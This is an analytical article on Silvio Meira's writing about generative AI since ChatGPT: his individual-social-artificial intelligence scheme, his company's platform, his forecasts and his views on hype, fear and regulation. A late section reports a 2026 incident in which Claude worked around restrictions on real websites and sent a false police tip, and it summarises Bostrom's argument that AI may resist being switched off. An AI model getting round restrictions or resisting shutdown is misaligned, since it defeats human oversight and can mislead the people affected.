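# Silvio Meira on generative AI since ChatGPT

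## Who is Silvio Meira, and what is his main idea about AI?

Silvio Meira (born 1955) is a Brazilian computer scientist, company founder and board member who writes and speaks about generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code from patterns learned from large amounts of data. He helped build the technology industry of Recife, a port city in northeastern Brazil. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, his main claim has been that AI adds a third kind of intelligence to the individual and group intelligence that societies already had, and that companies should plan with all three together.

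### Career and business interests

*A Construção do Futuro Digital em uma Trajetória de Inovação e Impacto* (2025), a tribute paper by Garcia, Almeida and colleagues, traces Meira's career. It is a better source for dates than for judgements, because first author Vinicius Garcia co-wrote Meira's 2023 e-book on AI and three of the four authors work in the department where Meira taught.

Meira studied electronic engineering at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica (ITA), the Brazilian air force's engineering school. In 1973 he encountered his first computer there, an IBM 1130, which drew him away from conventional engineering. He graduated in 1977 and joined the faculty of the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE) in Recife in 1978. He received a master's degree from UFPE in 1981 and a doctorate from the University of Kent in England in 1985, and is now an emeritus professor at UFPE. Garcia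 and colleagues credit him with supervising 27 doctoral theses and 120 master's dissertations, though a few pages earlier they put the total at more than 150.

In the 1990s, companies from São Paulo and elsewhere in southeastern Brazil were hiring away many of Recife's computing graduates. To give graduates a reason to stay, Meira, Fábio Silva and Ismar Kaufman set up CESAR in 1996, a private non-profit centre that solves technical problems for industry and reinvests what it earns. Meira was its chief scientist until 2014. In 2000 he also co-founded Porto Digital, a technology park whose board he chairs. The founders put the park in Recife's decayed historic centre instead of on a suburban campus. By 2024 it housed 475 companies with 21,551 workers and a combined revenue of 6.2 billion reais.

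Meira is now founder and chief scientist of TDS.company, a consultancy that sells digital strategy, products and training. He sits on the boards of the retailer Magazine Luiza and of CI&T, which sells technology services to other companies. He is also a member of CDESS, a council that advises Brazil's president on economic and social policy. An early 2024 interview in Brazil Journal also lists him on the boards of the homebuilder MRV and the security company Tempest. In it, Meira says that every company on whose board he sits is working with AI models. He has therefore seen companies try the technology firsthand, but he also earns money by advising them to take it seriously. When he tells a business audience that those who misunderstand AI will not survive, it is hard to separate his experience from his financial interest.

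### What he has published since ChatGPT

The fullest statement of his idea is *inteligências individual, social e artificial*, an e-book that TDS.company published in May 2023. It sets out definitions, thirteen principles and a long series of mostly invented examples. Meira wrote it with André Neves, Rui Belfort, Filipe Calegario and Vinicius Garcia, and all five hold posts at the company.

In the Brazil Journal interview, Meira commits himself to dates and numbers for AI's progress. Later in 2024 he wrote a survey, *Inteligência Artificial e suas Implicações Econômicas*, with the economist Carlos Primo Braga, a former World Bank director, for the business school Fundação Dom Cabral. They review academic and industry research, with references, and expressly decline to offer definitive predictions. Meira comes across as more cautious in the survey than in the interview. Where the two differ,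 the survey has references to support it, but the interview is the only one of the three texts in which the words are his alone.

A footnote to the survey lists further sources for it, including two 2024 pieces by Meira alone and one he wrote with Primo Braga the same year. For 2025, Garcia and colleagues name *Everything Platforms*, which he posted in February, *The Red Swan of AI in Consulting*, and the book *Inteligências social, artificial e individual*, whose title reorders the three terms of the 2023 e-book.

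A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a generative AI system that developers train on text. It processes and produces text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It builds an answer one token at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine which tokens it produces. Meira and Primo Braga note that parameter counts grew from about 117 million in OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020.

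The context window is the most tokens a model can process at once. Anything in a conversation outside the window has no effect on the answer. Meira calls this limit "tokens per interaction" and treats it as the measure of what a model can do. According to Brazil Journal, ChatGPT launched with a window of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

### Three intelligences

In the e-book's opening pages, Meira and colleagues write that AI is an essential part of a new "strategic space", in which individual, social and artificial intelligence connect and people consider all three together when they look for solutions. They don't define the phrase more strictly, but they seem to mean that an organisation facing a decision can draw on three sources of intelligence, and that it should plan their use jointly instead of buying an AI product and changing nothing else.

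They define intelligence practically, as the ability to apply knowledge, a stock of facts, to a task in a context. For example, a person who knows that a tomato is a fruit has knowledge, but needs intelligence to keep it out of the fruit salad. By this definition, a machine can have some intelligence without being conscious. They see no sign in present AI of qualia, the subjective side of experience, but say it may not need any to change society and the economy radically.

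Individual intelligence is one person's capacity to learn, reason, solve problems and adapt. The authors follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in treating it as a bundle of separate abilities. A new entrepreneur, for example, might combine a clear sense of her own aims with a talent for persuading investors and skill with market figures. The authors also follow Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, in holding that people build intelligence through experience and do not simply inherit it. They call individual intelligence the base of the other two.

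Social intelligence is a group's capacity to solve problems, and the example is a software team that writes a program none of its members could write alone. Artificial intelligence is the capacity of machines to learn, adapt and, "even if in a limited way", reason. The example is a system that uses past sales to predict which products will be popular next season.

Meira and colleagues define social intelligence, the middle term, in two ways. In some places it is something a group has, and in others it is a person's own skill at dealing with people, made up of empathy, communication and reading emotions. These are different, since a team of people with good social skills can still write bad software. The second meaning is already part of individual intelligence, because the entrepreneur's talent for persuading investors is one of Gardner's separate abilities. By the time of the Brazil Journal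 interview, Meira keeps only the first meaning, the intelligence of "groups or networks of people". That definition is better because it describes something no member of the group has alone.

### The thirteen principles

The thirteen principles are guidance for companies on how to apply this view. The first five are to recognise all three intelligences, respect the individual kind, promote the social kind, use the artificial kind responsibly, and make the three interact. Respecting individual intelligence includes hiring people for their skills and not their diplomas, and promoting social intelligence includes training staff to handle conflict. Two more principles, innovative positioning and a vision of the future, concern competition. Another, continuing education, extends training to a company's suppliers and partners as well as its own staff. The other five are ethical: digital ethics,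 sustainable implementation, a focus on humanity, equality, and universal inclusion.

Most of this is hard to disagree with, and the principles overlap a good deal. The same hypothetical case illustrates four of the thirteen (responsible use, digital ethics, equality and the vision of the future). In it, an AI system picks up old prejudices from its data and applies them when it selects job candidates. The remedy is much the same each time: varied training data and safeguards.

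The fifth principle, active interaction, is the main proposal, and Meira and colleagues explain it with an example. A strategist uses her own expertise to draft first ideas. Her team, whose members have different backgrounds, then widens the analysis and improves the solutions. Finally, an AI system criticises the result, analyses data and helps with the decision. Suppose a retailer is deciding whether to open a second warehouse. The strategist proposes a site, a colleague from deliveries points out that the road floods, and the AI system compares the plan with three years of orders and lists the assumptions that look weak.

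The paper then reverses the order. An AI system could have written the background material and the questions that structure the discussion at the start, and the group would have worked from those. In the warehouse case, the team would begin with a page of machine-written questions about demand, rent and transport, before anyone had proposed a site.

### The platform behind the example

That second version describes a product. The e-book's last chapter (pages 77–89 of 90) promotes strateegia, TDS.company's own online platform for group decisions, and Meira and colleagues write there that their work on the three intelligences ultimately takes shape in the platform. A company sets up a "journey", in the platform's terminology. The software generates a base text and "structuring questions", the same term as in the example under the fifth principle. Participants write their own contributions,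 comment on and "like" one another's, and debate them. The software summarises the debate, rates its maturity and highlights the most relevant suggestions. Each member then records how far they agree with the group's decision.

The authors also argue, principle by principle, that strateegia satisfies all thirteen, but the fit is loose in some places. For example, sustainable implementation means saving energy, cutting emissions and treating people fairly earlier in the e-book, but in the chapter on the platform it means that a business keeps revising its strategic decisions in small steps. Alpha Corp, the company that solves its dilemma with strateegia, is fictitious, and the authors report no results from a real customer.

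The e-book is partly sales material, but that doesn't make its idea wrong. People often build a product because they believe in the theory behind it, and TDS.company dates its work in this field to 2019, well before ChatGPT. Still, the e-book claims that companies that adopt the three intelligences will be better prepared for the future. That claim needs outside evidence, which the e-book does not provide.

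### Does the division explain anything?

Most of this comes down to "use AI together with people". The clearest evidence that Meira and colleagues offer for combining intelligences is a study of more than 1.2 million mammograms, in which doctors and AI together did better than either alone. That is a good reason to pair a professional with AI, but the study involves no group, so it supports the threefold scheme no more than it supports that general advice. Meira and colleagues describe no test of the scheme itself, which would have to compare how a team without AI, a single strategist with AI and a team with AI handle the same decision.

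The scheme also lacks guidance on the order of work, where a manager would most want help. The e-book has the AI system come in at the beginning or the end, and gives no reason to prefer either. The choice probably matters, because a team that starts from the AI's questions may never think of the ones it left out, while a team that brings in the AI last gets its objections when changing course is hard. In strateegia the AI goes first, which seems at odds with the claim that individual intelligence is the base of the other two.

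In one case, dividing intelligence into individual, social and artificial is more useful than dividing it into people and AI. Meira and colleagues imagine a company that runs AI over its employees' communications to find where they could collaborate better. The company and some employees may benefit, but all the employees now work under observation. "Use AI with people" doesn't distinguish the manager who reads the results from the staff whose messages were analyzed. Separating social from individual intelligence at least prompts readers to ask how a system affects the group as well as its user. Meira and colleagues call this pairing of social and artificial intelligence perhaps the most complex and least explored of the three, but give it only one paragraph and this example. The division is a fairly useful checklist, but it does not predict which arrangement of people and machines will do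 best.

### A tool, or a new dimension?

Meira has not always described AI the same way. Early in the e-book, Meira and colleagues write that AI is "not only a new tool". Eleven pages later, arguing against the fear that superior machines will exterminate humanity, they call AI "just" a tool, like any other technology (the quotation marks are theirs). Near the end they repeat, without the quotation marks, that technology is just a tool and that people have the power to shape the world.

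In the Brazil Journal interview, Meira no longer describes AI as a tool. "It is not a technology. It is not a platform," he says. "It is a new dimension of intelligence." He adds that people and companies must understand it that way, and not as a set of tools, if they want to survive.

Part of the conflict disappears when we consider what each statement is meant to deny. The e-book calls AI a tool where the aim is to calm people down and keep responsibility with humans. In the interview, Meira attacks managers' habit of treating AI as something to drop into their existing processes. He contrasts AI with inventory or logistics software, which follows rules written beforehand, whereas nobody knows in advance exactly what a language model will answer. That difference is real, and a manager who ignores it will supervise the system badly.

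But unpredictable software is still software, so the claim that AI is not a technology is false if taken literally. A survey Meira wrote with Primo Braga contradicted it within the year, describing "a new technological revolution" centred on AI and calling AI "this technology" throughout. The wording may be Primo Braga's, though Meira put his name to it. "Dimension" seems to be a term for executives who think they can buy AI like a new inventory system, more than a settled view of what AI is.

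Whether AI is called a tool or an agent still matters, because an agent does some of the work itself. The e-book's central hypothesis, that AI works best as an extension of human abilities, fairly describes a tool. In the interview, Meira also speaks of "intelligent and disembodied agents" that now stand beside individuals and groups. How much work a company can safely hand over to an agent depends on what language models can do.

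## What does he think language models can do, and have his forecasts held?

Meira has been more accurate about how language models fail than about how fast they would improve. In 2023 he and his co-authors thought that human-level AI was no nearer than it had ever been. Less than a year later, he told an interviewer that the equivalent of a modern Plato would arrive about 1,200 days after AI went online, and that models would handle billions of tokens at once by 2030.

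### As far from AGI as ever

Meira and colleagues write in the e-book that large language models are more than "fancy statistics". They cite the essay *Do large language models understand us?* in support, but don't answer its question themselves. They also point to abilities that nobody could predict. Researchers had found that some skills, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were almost absent in small models and appeared in larger ones of the same design.

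None of this changed their view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system able to do any intellectual task a person can do. Scientists spent decades trying to build systems that could use analogies, consider context and understand cause and effect. This proved far harder than they had imagined, so they moved to smaller projects that they could finish and perhaps sell. Language models revived the hope of AGI, but in May 2023 the authors thought that hope premature and wrote that we were as far from AGI as we had always been. In the next sentence, though, they wrote that language models were evolving very quickly and might be one of many paths to something like AGI, over years and "almost certainly" decades.

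These two statements are hard to reconcile. If language models may be a path to AGI and are moving quickly along it, AGI is getting closer. The most likely explanation is the authors' definition of AGI, which adds autonomy and social ability and ties both to the senses, consciousness, emotions and morality. Under that definition, a system could improve at every kind of intellectual work without getting closer to AGI. But the authors also say that AI may not need consciousness to change society. Some of what keeps AGI distant therefore has little to do with how much AI will matter, and a company can't plan much around the claim that AGI is "as far as ever".

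On the usual definition, the claim looks wrong in hindsight. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its best public model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is still well short of doing any task a person can do, but the gap has narrowed a great deal.

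By late 2024, Meira's published position had changed: he and Primo Braga drop the extra requirements and define AGI by intellectual tasks alone. They say that people still debate when or whether it will arrive, but report a "growing consensus" that transformative AI is near. The term refers to AI with very large effects on society, at the extreme comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and such effects may not require human-like intelligence. Transformative AI is more useful to forecast than AGI, because its effects on an economy can be judged without settling what it is like inside. Their evidence for a consensus is thin, however, since the reference they give dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. They also credit researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a list of milestones towards AGI, but cite a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who worked elsewhere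 at Google.

The e-book's remarks on how well people understand these tools have held up better. Meira and colleagues write that even the developers of these tools do not fully understand how they work. They worry that people will follow a system's advice while knowing less and less about how the system reached it, and they want to know which criteria it weighed and which alternatives it discarded. They concede that this may not be fully possible. It still wasn't in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that his team would put more effort into tools that would be useful sooner.

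### Are ChatGPT's users training it?

In the Brazil Journal interview, Meira says that ChatGPT's first 100 million users were not using the system at all: "They're training it. And for free." He adds that the company later got people to pay to do it.

This is partly true. OpenAI's data policy lets the company train future models on conversations from the free version and personal paid accounts, unless the user opts out through a setting available since April 2023. By default, OpenAI does not train on what business customers send it.

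But the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so what a user types can only affect a later version, and only if the company selects it for training. Meira seems to know this, since he speaks of training a system "that will be used later". His claim that people aren't using ChatGPT is still wrong, because someone who gets a letter drafted has used it, whatever OpenAI does with the conversation afterwards. Managers have a practical reason to check which kind of account their staff have before anyone pastes in company documents.

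### Errors that never end

The interviewer asked Meira whether hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, would end. He said that errors won't end because it is "computationally impossible" for any model to understand the universe as a whole. He thinks these errors will create many opportunities for improvement.

He is probably right that some errors will remain, but his reason doesn't explain the errors that trouble companies. A model can quote a law correctly, or reply "I don't know", without understanding the universe. Models invent things because they build answers out of likely continuations, and a false sentence can look as likely as a true one.

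Meira built several small agents that write text, including one that was an expert in law. That agent invented a new passage of the Brazilian Constitution even though he had given it the entire document.

He doesn't say how he supplied the text, and the cause of the mistake may depend on that. If the whole Constitution was in the context window, the model could still have started quoting an article and then generated text in the same style instead of copying the rest. If he uploaded a file, the software may have searched it and given the model only a few extracts, leaving out the article it needed. Either way, conventional software can catch the mistake by comparing every quoted sentence with the official text. A lawyer would still have to check whether the model had interpreted real articles correctly.

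Meira concludes from this episode that a language model is "not an exact information system, it's a creative information system". The warning is useful, but it confuses variation with invention. The same question can produce different answers because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness until the answers barely vary, but the model may then produce the same made-up article every time. A manager who asks a system the same question twice will therefore learn little about whether it is accurate.

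High examination scores don't show that a model is reliable either. Meira and Primo Braga cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4, its 2023 model, beat 90% of human candidates on the American bar examination. A model can do that and still make up part of a constitution. A law firm can use the score to estimate roughly how well the model answers examination questions, but not to predict which of its answers will be wrong.

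### A Plato in 1,200 days

Meira's boldest forecast, which he gave to Brazil Journal, is that it will take about 1,200 days to get from online AI to "the equivalent of a contemporary Plato". He based it on the roughly 1,200 years between Linear B, the oldest known form of written Greek, and Plato. Counted from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the 1,200 days ended on 14 March 2026.

The history is shaky. Linear B was a syllabic script that palace clerks used mainly for inventories, and it died out around 1200 BC. The Greeks later adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, and Plato wrote in that. The bigger problem is that Meira gives no mechanism or trend to justify matching a year of Greek history to a day of AI development. He also says in the same interview that we are in "a kind of Stone Age" of intelligent computing, which seems hard to reconcile with reaching the equivalent of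 Plato's Athens so soon.

He doesn't say what would count as success. He comes closest when he remarks that a person can ask an AI to "create a theory for me" for a given scenario, "and it does". But he says that models were already reaching this point in early 2024. If that is the test, the forecast had almost come true when he made it, and so predicted very little. A stricter test would require original work that specialists adopt because it is good.

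Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the best places to look, because experts can check a proof whoever produced it. Some months before the deadline, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's report *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The result was very impressive, but contest setters already know the answers to their problems. Models had also contributed to some research by then.

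Much stronger results came in the autumn. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which disproves the assumption but is useless in practice. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

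If the test is original intellectual work, Meira's date was about seven months late. That is impressively close for a forecast from early 2024, and much closer than the "decades" of the e-book, though his reasoning didn't support it.

None of this necessarily amounts to a Plato. People read Plato at least as much for his questions as for his answers, and it was a person who posed the Riemann hypothesis. Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at judging which ideas deserve pursuit. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and the paper's estimate of 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The test is small and covers only one field, but it concerns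 a skill that a Plato would need.

The autumn's results also bear on an older claim by Meira and colleagues, that what AI makes without human guidance may lack intention, which would make it "almost certainly" irrelevant. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result matters to the field, so the claim holds only if choosing the problem counts as guidance. In that case, people need to contribute much less than in the e-book's picture of humans and computers creating together.

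By September 2026, six months after the Plato deadline, Meira was making a different forecast. "Apps will die," he told Losada and Gazzi (2026) in *Silvio Meira prevê fim dos aplicativos na era da IA*, an interview in the newspaper Diario de Pernambuco about how AI will change professions, companies and access to services. This forecast is easier to check, since anyone can count how many apps people still use. Many people use ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's rival system, as apps.

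### Billions of tokens

Meira's other numerical forecasts are about the context window, which he uses to measure what a model can do. He told Brazil Journal that he expected windows of billions of tokens by 2030 and trillions by 2040.

His starting point contains a large mistake. He says that Gemini handles 700,000 tokens, which he equates with 60% of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a work of 40 million words. At three quarters of a word per token, 700,000 tokens is 525,000 words, or about 1.3% of the encyclopaedia. He probably confused words with tokens. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it said the context window could hold up to one million tokens, or over 700,000 words. Even 700,000 words would be less than 2% of the encyclopaedia, as the table shows.

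| Context window | Tokens | English words | Share of 40 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at launch | 4,000 | 3,000 | under 0.01% |
| Gemini, according to Meira | 700,000 | 525,000 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 1.5, according to Google | 1 million | 750,000 | 1.9% |
| Needed for 60% of the Britannica | 32 million | 24 million | 60% |
| Meira's forecast for 2030, at the least | 1 billion | 750 million | about 19 Britannicas |

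Meira's forecast of a billion-token context window by the end of 2030 could come true. Starting from one million tokens in February 2024, the largest window would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year. It would then have to double every year to reach a trillion by the end of 2040. Growth was much faster at first. The largest window grew 250-fold between ChatGPT's launch and Gemini 1.5, in under fifteen months. Growth then slowed. In April 2025, fourteen months after Gemini 1.5, Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, ten times Google's figure. Starting from Meta's number, reaching a billion by the end of 2030 requires growth by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

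One reason why it might not is the amount of computation required. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a window a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. Developers have designs that need less computation because they skip or compress part of the text. But Meira defines his measure as the information to which a model can pay attention *coherently*, and a model that processes a billion tokens this way doesn't obviously meet that definition. His legal agent had the whole Constitution and still made up a passage, so the amount of text a model can accept is a poor measure of how well it uses that text.

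Meira promises that in 2030 a single conversation will be able to hold all literature in Portuguese and everything that newspapers have ever published in the language. Even a context window of billions of tokens would be too small for that. A daily paper that prints 50,000 words per issue would fill a billion tokens in about 41 years. At that rate, the archive of the Diario de Pernambuco, which has existed since 1825, would alone come to nearly five billion tokens. A system can search a large archive and read only the relevant pages, but that doesn't require a giant window.

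Meira expects that by 2040, models with context windows of trillions of tokens will build their own models of the world, change their own rules when the world changes, and stop guessing answers "with a certain probability". A longer window gives a model more to read, but the model still chooses likely tokens using the same fixed parameters, so a system that revises its own rules would need a different design. Meira and Primo Braga describe one candidate, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules and which NASA is exploring for planning space missions. They present it as a way to make AI more robust and easier to interpret, and don't link it to the length of the context window.

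## How does he answer hype and fear, and what rules does he want?

When Brazil Journal asked Meira how people usually react to AI, he answered, "Shock combined with hysteria." People outside computing think there was a big bang, he said, but people who followed the field had been discussing it for at least 20 years. Companies had used computers since the 1950s, but the public hardly noticed computing until 1995, when the internet let programmers publish code to everyone. He said something similar happened in 2022, when AI went online.

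Meira and colleagues support this in the e-book with figures from medicine. They write that work on AI for medical images is about 70 years old, which seems too long, since AI's founders only named the field in 1956. Their better evidence is that researchers published 100 to 150 papers a year on the subject in 2007–2008 and 1,000 to 1,100 a year a decade later.

None of this makes the shock unreasonable, because people can work on a technology for decades without knowing when it will start to work well. Meira partly concedes this. He says in the same interview that what models could do by early 2024 "was not expected to be happening now", and that even specialists had a "holy crap" moment. If specialists were surprised too, the public's surprise can't come only from not knowing the history.

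AI's history is more useful against hype. Meira and Primo Braga recall that AI has been through several "winters", when funding and interest fell because earlier promises had not come true. Remembering them should make people slower to believe new promises, but Meira still promised a Plato in 1,200 days.

### The Skynet syndrome

In the e-book, Meira and colleagues are harder on what they call the Skynet syndrome, a deep fear that machines of superior intelligence will dominate and exterminate people. The name comes from the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

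Their explanation is mostly about money. Part of the press feeds anxiety about the unknown because it sells headlines, as Orson Welles did in 1938 with a radio play about an alien invasion that many listeners took for news. Consultancies then sell protection from the danger. The authors compare this to the Cold War, when fear of nuclear attack kept money flowing into defence. Frightened people avoid AI and stop experimenting with it, just when it could help them think and create. The authors call this a vicious circle of anxiety and profit, and their remedy is experimentation, education and awareness.

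This may explain why people hear so much about extermination, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to worry. The Cold War comparison weakens the authors' case, because the missiles were real even though arms makers profited from the fear of nuclear attack. Their other reason for calm is that AI is "just" a tool, whose benefits and risks depend on how people manage and regulate it. But those who fear losing control of AI doubt that people will be able to keep managing it, so the authors are assuming the point in dispute.

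Evidence of the paralysis is also hard to find. The authors name no company that held back out of fear, and Meira and Primo Braga note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Fear can't have been the main public response, though it surely kept some people away.

If profit makes a message suspect, the e-book is suspect too, because TDS.company sells AI strategy. Consultancies can profit from clients' fear of AI or from their fear of missing out on it. Meira's warning that companies which misunderstand AI won't survive also appeals to fear, and it should be judged on its evidence, like the warnings he dismisses.

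The e-book's list of those who profit also leaves out the companies that build AI. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, recall that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives warned the US Congress of "existential risks" in 2023 and even asked for an agency to license AI models. Two years later the industry's message in Congress was very different, which the three Brazilian experts attribute partly to its new closeness to the Trump administration. Self-interest could explain either message, since licences can keep out smaller rivals and a lack of rules saves money, but the change in message did not reduce the risk itself.

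The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi voices a suspicion similar to Meira's in Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' interview *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, whose full title also lists vested interests and greed.

### Science fiction, for now

A year after the e-book, Meira and Primo Braga take the same fear more seriously. They summarise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that once AGI exists, AI systems could improve themselves without human help until they reach "superintelligence". People might then no longer be able to understand or control the technology around them.

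The summary omits a step, because a system nobody understands could still be harmless. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a system with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. It could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them.

Meira and Primo Braga cite a 2023 forecast that ranked AI and nuclear war as the most likely causes of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone within 70 years. They also mention a 2024 thesis that superintelligence destroys the civilisations that build it, which would explain why we have never heard from aliens. The AI industry tends to dismiss such speculation, they write, though that hardly fits Altman's testimony the year before.

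They themselves conclude that loss of control is still science fiction, but that geopolitical and commercial incentives to build more powerful systems tend to outweigh concern for safety. They add that AI has military as well as civilian uses, and that an arms race can't be ruled out. Those incentives make it much less comforting that loss of control is still fiction. If companies and governments won't slow down for safety, it could become real before anyone knows how to deal with it.

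The survey's passage on Bostrom seems to reflect the views of Meira's co-author, Primo Braga, rather than a change in Meira's own. The survey draws on earlier texts, including *Oppenheimer, Turing e o Apocalipse*, a newspaper column that Primo Braga wrote alone in October 2023. The two that Meira wrote alone are an e-book about software engineering and *I3: Innovation x Irrationality = Impact*, an essay he posted in July 2024 on SSRN, a site for research papers. Meira doesn't bring up existential risk in the Brazil Journal interview, where he speaks for himself. Titles and an omission from one interview are weak evidence, and Meira did sign the survey, but the passage doesn't prove that he now fears what he once called a syndrome.

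Events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss fears about AI as "science fiction". In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One version sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

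This is far from Bostrom's scenario. Claude had not made itself superintelligent, Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the company was able to cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. But ordinary commercial software got around a restriction and its developer failed to notice for weeks, which is a small loss of control. The e-book's choice between a killer machine and "just" a tool does not cover such a case.

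The evidence for the claim about incentives is mixed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had fallen short in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. So safety sometimes takes priority over releasing a model, at least for a while, though OpenAI released a later model in November.

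Brazil's President Lula, whom Meira advises on the CDESS council, takes a darker view than either text. In June 2026 he called AI a monster that will escape human control, according to Meio News' *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle*.

### Euphoria, bubbles and Nicolelis

Meira doesn't appear to have said publicly whether investment in AI is a bubble. His co-author Primo Braga (2024) has raised the question, and called the euphoria in financial markets indisputable in a newspaper column, *Momentos de euforIA*. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had risen about 290% in twelve months.

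In the survey, Meira and Primo Braga say only that markets have so far embraced AI, and that this could change if AI disrupts society. This worry differs from the fear of a bubble, which bursts when investors stop believing in the profits, because a public backlash could hurt even a profitable industry. Investors had both worries when AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. They doubted the returns on AI spending and feared that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data centre construction, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*.

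The Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of brain-machine interfaces, is far more dismissive of AI than Meira. In Terra's August interview *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he says that if AI ended, it would make no difference to ordinary people. He thinks the idea that digital computers can reproduce the brain or the mind is an 80-year-old illusion. He says AI companies make no profit and depend on rising valuations, so they tell investors they are creating a god. He calls this the "marketing of fear", meaning the use of insecurity and urgency to make people buy.

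Nicolelis and Meira both think someone is selling fear. Meira thinks this fear keeps people away from AI, while Nicolelis thinks it attracts money. Both can be right, because a story about an all-powerful machine may scare an employee and excite an investor. But by Nicolelis's definition, Meira's warning that companies must understand AI or die is also marketing of fear.

Nicolelis's own position has a problem. In the same interview he says that human work in journalism, illustration and audiovisual production is disappearing. Two months earlier, in Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026), he had warned that AI's advance without public debate threatened jobs, education, democracy and national sovereignty. He may mean that AI doesn't benefit ordinary people, which is compatible with it harming them. But in that case AI's disappearance would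 make a difference to illustrators, among others.

Meira is more persuasive when he denies that an AI-dominated future is inevitable than when he tells companies to adapt to a change he treats as settled. That advice leaves little room to ask whether some uses of AI are worth having.

### Rules for systems nobody fully understands

The worries Meira and colleagues take seriously are much more ordinary than extermination. They want to know how a system reaches its advice, and they ask users to look for bias, consider the social and political setting of a decision, and insist that someone is accountable for it. In schools, they want pupils, families and teachers to be able to understand how a system chooses material and assesses pupils, and they call for clear regulation to protect pupils' data.

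But a law can't usefully demand a complete explanation if nobody can give one. In their survey, Meira and Primo Braga cite a study of commercial facial recognition systems, which misclassified up to 34% of images of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of those of light-skinned men. The researchers didn't need to know how the systems worked, because they could compare the answers with the right ones. A regulator could partly solve the problem by requiring the same kind of test for systems that nobody can explain. Meira and Primo Braga don't suggest this themselves, but they do describe independent audits of AI as a fast-growing field that matters most in areas such as finance and health.

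Meira and colleagues ask for a general approach to governance that is cautious, based on evidence and flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and society. They want governments, companies, researchers, ethicists, users and affected communities to take part. Caution and evidence can conflict, because evidence of harm often appears only after people have started using a system, while caution may mean acting before that. Meira and colleagues don't say which should prevail when the possible harm is severe.

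In the survey, Meira and Primo Braga call coordinated regulation between countries one of today's great challenges, and want Brazil to help write global rules that favour peace and cooperation. Within Brazil, they want rules that promote innovation while protecting individual and collective rights. They speak well of the European Union's 2024 AI regulation, which places stricter demands on riskier uses. They also acknowledge that aims such as protecting free expression and fighting fake news can conflict, but offer no way to choose between them. The Brazilian government's 2024 AI plan gave regulation and governance less than half a percent of its budget, which suggests they were a low priority.

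Brazil's main attempt at such rules is bill PL 2338/2023, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the bill, a system's risk level depends on its use. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may count as low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when the authorities use it for mass surveillance in public. In the same article, Paula Guedes of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede said the bill guarantees a minimum of safety. She wanted the deputies to take up further issues, and stressed copyright because digital artists were already losing work to AI.

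The Chamber had still not passed the bill in late 2025. That August, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, explained the Senate's version to companies and warned them that it could change.

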